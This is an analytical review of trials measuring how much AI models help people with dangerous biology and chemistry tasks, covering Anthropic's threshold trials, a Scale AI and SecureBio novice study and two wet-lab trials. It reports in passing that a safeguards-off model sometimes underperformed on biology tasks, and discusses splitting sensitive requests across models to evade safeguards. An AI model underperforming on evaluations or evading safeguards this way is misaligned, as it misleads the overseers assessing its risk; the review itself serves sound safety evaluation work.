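In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions for vetted users. It had also reworded CB-2. Anthropic had conceded in the Mythos Preview card that many models already qualified on a literal reading of "significantly help", because they made experts more productive. Under the new wording, Anthropic asked whether a well-resourced team with the model could do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

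This changes the estimand as well as the people to recruit. The two thresholds correspond to different comparisons:

- help for novices: E[Y(novice, model)] − E[Y(novice, internet)]
- substitution for specialists: E[Y(generalist, model)] − E[Y(leading specialist, internet)]

A large difference in a novice trial supports the first claim. Supporting the second claim requires a difference near or above zero and a comparison group of people who are scarce by definition.

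The trial closest to the second comparison used a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave each pair Mythos 5 and 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this trial its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability.

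Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise cannot show this, because no pair worked without the model and the specialists might have had no advantage on this task anyway. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five. But the specialists also had the model, so matching them may be harder than the threshold requires. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but that is a forecast of what a comparison group would have done.

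Two other trials dealt with weapons. In one, seven chemists with doctorates had access to Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift but gave no scores. In the other, five teams planned a biological scenario, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

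The comparison groups shrank as the threshold rose. The Opus 4.5 trial had 11 experts without a model, the Mythos Preview trial had six biologists and the Mythos 5 chemistry trial had three chemists. Expert time is expensive and fewer people qualify at higher thresholds, so the comparisons behind the highest-stakes decisions are the least precise.

| Model | Participants | Comparison | Task | Outcome | Sample size | Uplift |
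|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, version not named (2024) | Background not stated | Internet only | Basic laboratory protocols | Task performance | 8 in total | None detected |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) | Contractors, described as novices | Internet only | Weapon acquisition plan | Rubric score | 8–10 per group | 2.53× and 1.70× |
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Doctoral-level experts | Internet only | Virology protocol | Rubric score and critical failures | 10 with model, 11 without | 1.97× |
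| Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with doctorates | Internet only | Virology protocol | Critical failures | 10 and 12 with a model, 6 without | No ratio stated; 6.6 and 4.3 failures |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with doctorates | None described | Catastrophic scenario | Expert judgement | 10 | Not measurable |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Chemists with doctorates | Internet only | New chemical agent | Expert ratings | 7 with model, 3 without | "Significant", no figure |
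| Mythos 5 (2026) | Teams of three | None described | Catastrophic scenario | Team reports and expert ratings | 5 teams | Moderate to high, by the teams' own account |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | Generalist biologists, paired with model experts | Specialists with the same help | Crop protection | Quality and feasibility | 3 pairs against 3 | Two generalist pairs ranked first and second |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but was close to it. It gave most weight to the model's weakness at open-ended ideas and its poor strategic judgement, including a tendency to carry out plans after detecting their flaws. The release decision no longer depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research, and began a programme to give vetted users access to those capabilities.

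A new model does not always require a new trial. The policy requires a new risk analysis only when a model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of a later release, warns that slow tests graded by experts may become impractical as models improve. It urges developers to build automated tests, although these would not measure uplift.

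### From an uplift ratio to a decision

The Opus 4 trial shows that an uplift ratio near the threshold can be inconclusive. Anthropic did not say what its "± 13" meant. If it is a standard deviation and each group had eight people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift is about 1.7 to 3.7. If it is a standard error, the interval is about 0.8 to 7.5. Both intervals include the threshold of 2.8, so "unable to rule out" was a fair reading even though the estimate was below it.

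With lower and upper lines, a consistent rule would be:

- rule the capability out if the whole interval is below the lower line
- conclude that the model has it if the whole interval is above the upper line
- otherwise, treat the trial as undecided

On the more favourable reading of "± 13", Anthropic would have needed nearly 120 people per group to rule out a true value of 2.8 with an estimate of 2.53.

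Anthropic was less cautious with Opus 4.5, deciding that it did not need ASL-4 safeguards even though its result of 1.97 was much closer to the threshold of 2 than 2.53 had been to 2.8. If the comparison group had scored half a percentage point lower, the ratio would have reached 2. Anthropic had other reasons for its decision, including outside testers who found only some increase in risk, and it regarded the threshold as highly conservative. It also treats such thresholds as guides, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination after weighing all the evidence. That is sensible for trials this small, but it means that an outsider cannot predict the decision from the published threshold.

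The upper threshold for Opus 4 had a more basic fault, because no result could reach it. The threshold was an uplift of 5, but the comparison group scored 25 per cent, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, pointed this out and quoted a reply, apparently from Anthropic's staff, conceding that the metric "is a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible too, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

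A ratio of rubric scores, however precise, doesn't measure how much Claude changes the chance of a successful attack. Every plan in the Opus 4 trial contained a critical failure, so judged on paper, none would have succeeded, with or without Claude. The ratio could also understate the danger. Suppose an attack needed five independent steps, and the average score were the chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all five would be about 0.1 per cent at a score of 25 per cent and 10 per cent at a score of 63 per cent, a hundredfold increase. If laboratory skill were the real obstacle, there might be no increase. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how measured uplift translates into the real world, and said it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Readers would need that model to check why a ratio of 2.8 was acceptable but 5 was not.

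### What developers leave out

Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, though it gives its full assessment to outside testers. Other omissions have no obvious security purpose. The cards for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview do not state whether participants were randomly assigned to get the model, whether graders knew which group each plan came from, or how many people dropped out. Anthropic also reports an average of 5.8 critical failures with Opus 4.5 in that model's own card but 5.6 in the card for Mythos Preview, and does not explain the difference.

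Because human trials take time, Anthropic runs them on an earlier version of the model than the one it releases. For Mythos Preview, it used automated tests to check that the earlier version's capabilities were comparable to those of the released model. For Mythos 5, it made no direct comparison but expected the two versions to be broadly similar. Anthropic also found that the safeguards-off version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, which could have slightly lowered the measured uplift.

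Anthropic nevertheless published more than its competitors in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic, on Opus 4, and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list seems to cover only the models current at the time, since OpenAI and Meta had both reported trials in 2024. Some companies may also have kept trials private, since a few of the teams Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected to do so.

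## Novices answering expert biology questions: Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026

Anthropic's trials relied on specialists to mark long plans and protocols, which is slow and expensive. Questions with known answers are much easier to mark, and a team can put the same questions to novices, experts and models working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) used eight benchmarks in this way. The team came from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, with researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Novices with access to several language models were far more accurate than novices with the internet alone, but models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

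### Two cohorts and eight benchmarks

Ten people without a science or engineering background, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered 206 questions from six of the benchmarks. A separate group of 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, did four coding tasks from the other two.

The Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test cover practical laboratory problems. Each of their questions lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true ones. LAB-Bench tests research skills such as reading figures and searching databases. World Class Biology and Humanity's Last Exam ask for short written answers. The coding tasks include programming simulated laboratory equipment and a long design exercise in virology.

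In the comparison condition, participants could search the web but not use a language model. In the other, they could also use any of several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with safeguards in place. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes, for 168 of the 206 questions, to 13 hours, for one task. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. On most benchmarks, scores with models kept rising during the session, while scores without them barely changed. A test lasting only a few minutes would therefore probably have understated the uplift.

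### What the fourfold figure measures

The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is a ratio of only about three and a half. The difference arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

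Here p₁ is accuracy with models and p₀ is accuracy without them. An odds ratio above one exceeds the ratio p₁/p₀, and the gap widens as correct answers become more common. At 5 per cent accuracy without models, the ends of the interval correspond to about 12 and 27 per cent accuracy with them, so the uplift is clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. These are the mean scores that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail, on a scale from 0 to 1:

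| Benchmark or task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | – | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) | 0.310 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.325 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.633 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) | – |
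| Coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |
| Long virology design exercise | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |

Four benchmarks had scores from experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had at least 90 minutes. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so they might have scored higher with more time. The result is still remarkable given the novices' lack of expertise.

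### The person, the model and both together

Testing the models alone as well gives a three-way comparison. Besides the uplift, researchers can then calculate how much the person adds to the model:

person's contribution = E[Y(person with model)] − E[Y(model alone)]

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the uplift was 0.309 and the person's contribution, measured against the average model, was 0.002. Participants did about as well as if they had picked a model at random and copied its answer. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the person's contribution was −0.239, so participants submitted worse answers than the average model gave.

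People can make a negative contribution because they do not accept everything a model tells them. The participants' notes suggest that about 83 per cent tried to check the models' output and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may reject the good one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Part of the gap may also be an artefact of choosing the best model after marking, since participants could not know beforehand which one it would be.

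For risk assessment, this means the novices' scores understate how much the same models could help a more skilled user, so uplift could grow without any new model. The Oxford trial, described later, also found that the model alone assessed medical symptoms better than members of the public who used it.

Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model scored 0.211, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people and models working together helps on open-ended problems. The evidence for this is thin, because the benchmark contributed only 18 questions and a score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers, about one more than the best model's score. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted online in full, so the team stopped collecting data for that benchmark early.

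### Benchmark questions as an outcome

Models had already done well on this kind of question without human help. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that performance improved greatly between late 2022 and April 2025. The new study could therefore test whether novices would benefit from this ability through ordinary conversation with a model.

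Fixed questions make that test easier than it would be in a real project, where a person must first notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately. The question writer has already done both, often listing possible answers as well, and the participant can paste all of it into a chat window. According to the coded notes, about 80 per cent of participants with access to models asked for a direct answer at least once. One wrote that there was little to do beyond asking the model the questions.

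The scores also do not show whether anyone could have acted on the answers. Participants with models were more confident, but when they claimed to be 100 per cent certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for participants without models.

### The task where models did not help

The only benchmark without uplift was the long virology design exercise, in which participants had up to 13 hours to work through six parts. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

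Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, which turned a task of finding the right method into one of understanding a paper. The comparison group therefore had the internet plus the most useful document on it, a much stronger alternative than the internet alone. If the explanation is right, much of the models' value on such a task comes from finding the right source.

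The study cannot confirm this, because no group did the exercise without the paper. Refusals are another possible cause. When the team ran four models on the exercise without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. The team also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants, so it marked the final part on seven criteria for people and ten for models. This makes the comparison between people and models unreliable on this task, but it does not bias the comparison between the two groups of people.

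Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, says in its account of the study that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The DNA fragments task, which had a five-hour limit, fits that description, but the longest task showed no gain.

### Ten people and many questions

Participants alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, rather than being assigned a condition at random, so each person could serve as their own comparison. This removes differences in general ability from the comparison, which is valuable with so few people. However, something a participant learned from a model on one question could help them on the next question without one, which would make the uplift look smaller.

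Having many questions does not make up for having few people. If the true uplift varies from person to person, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

τ² ÷ K + σ² ÷ N

where K is the number of people, N is the number of answers, τ² is the variance of uplift between people and σ² covers everything else. More questions reduce only the second term. Suppose uplift varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten people, the first term alone would leave a 95 per cent margin of about 7 points either way, however many questions they answered. The measured difference was about 12 points. The study is thus better evidence about these questions than about novices in general.

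The study classified participants as novices based on their own accounts of their background. One person in the comparison condition mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Some participants had evaluated language models or written prompts for them, and most of those answering the written questions were in-person staff paid by the hour. These participants may have been better at using models than an ordinary novice. The team also trusted the comparison group not to use models privately, reasoning that hourly pay gave them little incentive to cheat.

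### Several models as one treatment

Most earlier studies gave participants a single model. Zhang and colleagues let their participants choose between models because a real user, including a malicious one, can compare answers or turn to another model after a refusal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most popular, accounting for about a third of all messages.

This makes the treatment more realistic but harder to define. The estimate is for free access to whatever models were available in mid-2025, and that changed during the study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which the team added halfway through data collection. The team found that this had no significant effect on the results, but only 11 per cent of participants used the model, so the team could easily have missed an effect.

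A developer deciding whether to release one model needs a different quantity:

E[Y(all models)] − E[Y(all models except this one)]

This quantity could be close to zero for every model in the study even though access to all of them together helped a great deal, because people who lost one model could use another. A release decision based on it alone might therefore approve each model in turn while the total risk rose.

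### Whether the safeguards were tested

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports.

The figure comes from notes that participants wrote after each task, which a language model then labelled. The suggested topics included moments when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but none mentioned safeguards directly, so a participant who wrote nothing about safeguards was counted as having no difficulty with them. The same labelling recorded model refusals for 22 per cent of the comparison group, although that group had no model to use. The percentages match 69 out of 77 rather than a count of 57 people, so the analysis probably counted the same person separately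 on different benchmarks.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, raises a more basic objection, that only the long virology exercise was truly dual-use (useful for harm as well as for good) and the other questions were too benign to trigger a refusal. This goes too far, since questions about handling human pathogens can plausibly serve both purposes. But models are supposed to answer some dual-use questions, and a lack of refusals on those is no evidence that safeguards fail when they are needed. To measure what safeguards prevent, a study would need tasks that models normally refuse and a group using the same models with safeguards off, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o trial.

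According to the post, Zhang and colleagues also never examined whether participants split a sensitive request into harmless pieces and sent them to different models, although this was one reason for offering several. They logged all queries except those to Google's Deep Research tool, so a later analysis could check for this. They did not test their suggestion that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals. Such answers would also mislead legitimate researchers whose questions looked suspicious.

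### Low scores and the case for the design

*Novice Uplift?* also objects that 17 per cent accuracy is still low, whatever the multiplier. This matters to anyone who needs a whole sequence of steps to work. But the questions were hard and the marking was strict. Random guessing would get every statement right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. Experts scored only 22 per cent on the virology test. On the three tests with multi-statement questions, novices with models also came closer to the correct answer when the team gave partial credit.

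Scale Labs defends the design by arguing that risk depends heavily on how people use a model, not just on the model's ability, so evaluators should watch people work with models over long sessions. The three-way comparison supports this argument even if the headline figure is imprecise, because neither the novices' unaided scores nor the models' scores would have predicted how well the novices did with the models.

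The study took place entirely on computers, and Zhang and colleagues call its relevance to physical laboratories an open question. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, contrasts it with *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which novices with models completed a laboratory workflow no more often than novices without them. The commentary attributes the different results to the fact that this study measured knowledge and reasoning, while the other measured physical execution. It recommends testing a case that neither study covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and trained staff or an automated laboratory then carries it out.

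## Novices in a biology laboratory: Los Alamos and Active Site

Zhang and colleagues' participants only answered questions about laboratory work, but two other studies had novices do it in a real laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a pilot with ten people, and Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial with 153. Active Site's trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the main tasks with and without language models, and researchers disagree about why.

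### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) distinguish uplift in skill from uplift in knowledge. Skill-based uplift, which they also call "real uplift", occurs when an AI system enables an untrained person to carry out a complex technical task competently. Written plans and test scores cannot measure it.

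The team recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned five of them to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the other five to use the internet alone. Everyone had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which is a common procedure in biological research. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and people who failed could try once more.

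Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in favour of the group with the model would occur by chance about one time in four. After the second attempts, the paper reports four successes with the model and three without, but it describes only one additional success in the group without the model, which would make two.

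An expert also helped participants who got stuck. Four people without the model and two with it failed their first attempt, so this help probably benefited the comparison group more and narrowed the final gap. The team accepted this because it wanted everyone to get as far as possible, to see where people had trouble.

Watching people work revealed problems that a written test would miss. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio, but they found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which the team called the "red-button problem". Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

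### Choosing a task that can show uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues drew up five criteria for a good laboratory task, in order of importance:

- safe, so that no likely mistake creates a hazard
- resolving, meaning that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete it
- representative of what someone would do under a stated threat model
- segmented, so that people can attempt later parts after failing earlier ones
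- objective, with measured results that do not depend on an observer's opinion

The pilot's task was not very good at showing whether the model helped, since people without it mostly succeeded. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had the same weakness. The Los Alamos team suggests making such tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. That would lower the comparison group's success rate, but the result would depend on how well the model deals with the chosen obstacle, which a real attacker might never meet.

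A task can also be so hard that hardly anyone succeeds even with a model, which leaves almost no successes to compare. The criterion of "very few to zero" successes in the comparison group therefore works only when the model has a large effect.

The team also concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because people and settings vary too much, and recommended collecting detailed measurements and observations at each stage instead. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants. Observation is most useful for explaining how a model helped or hindered its users. Active Site's trial combined a preregistered comparison with detailed records of what participants did.

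### The design of the Active Site trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many already knew some biology. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

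Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks disconnected so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

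For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but had to work out how to use the equipment. They also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

Before assigning the groups, Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, with exercises unrelated to the tasks. Because both groups had the same training, any difference between them reflects access to the models. Participants could use their assigned resources only during sessions, on devices that Active Site supplied.

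| Resource | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, videos, textbooks, scientific papers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Blocked | Allowed |
| Other companies' language models | Blocked | Blocked |
| Forums and social media | Reading only | Reading only |
| Email, chatrooms and messaging | Blocked | Blocked |

Active Site also blocked search engines' AI summaries for the internet-only group. The models ran without safety classifiers, although this does not remove refusals learned in training. The model group received new models as the three companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the study ended. The treatment was therefore access to a set of models that changed over the summer.

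Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and combined the two groups' samples into one set before passing them on. After the trial, Active Site lowered the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because it had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. The analysts did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen a mark that favoured one of them.

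### How many people succeeded

The primary outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models achieved this (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent).

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
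| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

These are intention-to-treat results, so they include 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Active Site counted them as not completing. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI at some point, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

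Active Site warns that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the primary result. A difference of one person is no reason to think that the models did harm. People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. If passing one of the two harder core tasks were independent of passing the other, about two people in each group would have passed both. At least five did so without models and four with them. Much of the variation in the primary outcome therefore probably came from differences between people, which access to a model did little to change.

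The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.059), and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.1. People with access to models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the other group.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This analysis does not compare the full randomised groups, although 64 people remained in each. Active Site also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. It concluded that access to models "did improve" cell culture performance, but "probably improved" would be fairer.

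### What the forecasters expected

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion study in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, forecast the trial's results. They expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. Active Site had used pilot simulations to plan the trial around even higher success rates, 18.8 and 40.4 per cent.

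Whether the trial refuted the forecast depends on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The forecasters expected models to add 15 percentage points to the success rate. The confidence interval for the measured difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, which rules out a gain that large. But the forecast implied a ratio of 2.25 between the success rates with and without models, which lies within the interval for the measured ratio. The trial is therefore strong evidence that models did not help many more of these novices succeed, but it cannot exclude a doubling of a very low success rate.

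The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters about a different result. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently did not expect the risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. Because they saw both together, it is hard to know how much each contributed to the agreement.

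### Counting partial progress

The primary outcome counts a participant who completes nine steps out of ten as a failure, just like one who never starts. To capture some of this partial progress, Active Site had preregistered a milestone for each task. The model group reached more milestones in growing cells, assembling DNA and measuring RNA, and about the same number in producing the virus. None of these differences was significant.

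A finer analysis divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry forward. Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had started or asking for materials.

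Active Site then estimated how much access to models helped people progress through each task, using a proportional-odds model:

log-odds of reaching at least step k = cₖ + d × access

Here, access is 1 for people with models and 0 for everyone else, cₖ reflects how hard it is to reach step k, and d is the effect of access. The estimated probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81 to 96 per cent across tasks. But the formula assumes that access has the same effect at every step of a task. In DNA assembly, the group with models led until the last step, so a single value of d can look favourable even though slightly fewer people with models finished.

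For a threat model that ends with a working product, partial progress is useful evidence only if it predicts eventual success. If participants simply ran out of time, those who had got further would probably finish first in a longer trial. If they could not get past the last step, reaching it sooner would make little difference. A trial that stops after eight weeks cannot fully test whether partial progress predicts success.

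### The pooled estimate

Active Site also combined all five tasks in a single Bayesian model. This analysis was post hoc, meaning that the team decided on it after seeing how few people had succeeded. In simplified form, it is:

log-odds that person i succeeds at task j = aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼ × accessᵢ

Here, aⱼ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's general skill and bⱼ is the effect of access on that task. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so data from the other tasks help to estimate the effect on a task with few successes.

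In the pooled estimate, access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate is higher because the statistical model includes the better results on individual tasks.

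Borrowing information in this way is reasonable if language models help to a similar degree across tasks. That is doubtful here, since participants got useful instructions for growing cells but often got wrong ones for assembling DNA. Five tasks are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between them. Active Site did try three other versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar pooled estimates. The estimate supports a modest average benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, but it applies to novices using the language models of mid-2025.

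### How participants used the models

To find out why access made so little difference, Active Site recorded chats, searches and time spent on different websites. People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the result was not due to the group ignoring them. But individual use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short units of text).

About 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot what was going wrong. This figure could be too high, because Active Site could not count images that people sent to Claude. Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

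Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Active Site attributes the first group's disappointment to the models and not to the difficulty of the work.

The team then checked whether the effect of access differed between kinds of people, but only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. It found no clear difference by nonverbal reasoning, previous biology experience or previous experience with language models. People who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed whether or not they had access to a model.

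These tests could easily have missed a real difference. The interval for previous biology experience ranges from a much smaller benefit for more experienced people to a somewhat larger one. A trial of 153 people can only roughly estimate the average effect on growing cells, and it has far less power to compare that effect between subgroups.

Heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at growing cells either. Active Site takes this as evidence against the simple view that more use produces better results. But the trial did not assign how much participants used the models. Someone whose cells kept dying would have had more reason to ask for help, so heavy use could go with failure even if the answers were useful. A future trial could measure the effect of heavier use by randomly assigning some people to extra training or regular prompting.

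### What the transcripts revealed

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio and RAND looked more closely at such mistakes in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task.

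Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12 eventually succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was laboratory skill.

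But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

| | Original analysis | Transcript analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who could have succeeded in the practical work | 56 | 29 |
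| People who did succeed | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 21% | 41% |

The recount also shows a weakness in the step-by-step measure, because a participant could pass the "correct materials" step by ordering so many pieces that the right ones were among them. A better measure would have recorded which materials participants used.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway. The 41 per cent success rate comes from people who chose correctly, and they may also have been more careful or capable in the laboratory, so the rate is probably too high an estimate for the others.

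Even so, it gives a rough idea of how much difference better advice could have made. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 per cent of the model group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet-only group. Perfect advice on this one decision might therefore have produced a substantial uplift, though less than a doubling.

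To judge the effect of wrong advice, researchers also need to know what people would have done without it. If the internet-only group made just as many wrong choices, the models did not help with this step, but they did not make it worse. A transcript can show where a conversation went wrong, but to estimate how much harm the mistake did, researchers need to record the same choices in both groups.

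### Rival explanations

Several explanations could each be partly right. Some would mean that the models gave little help, and another only that the trial could not measure their help precisely.

Many biosecurity researchers regard tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to making biological weapons. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle and sense memory. Hindustan Times quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale as saying that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The article adds that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and correct the next one. A model can describe a movement or suggest why an experiment failed, but the novice must still perform the movement and notice what happened.

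Revill and Jefferson argue, however, that information and communications technology has already partly eroded this barrier. YouTube's popularity in the trial is consistent with their argument, since a video can show a technique that is difficult to describe. YouTube also gave the comparison group a good source of practical instruction, which left less for a model to add. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, asks whether AI lowers this barrier meaningfully or mainly helps with knowledge that people can already write down.

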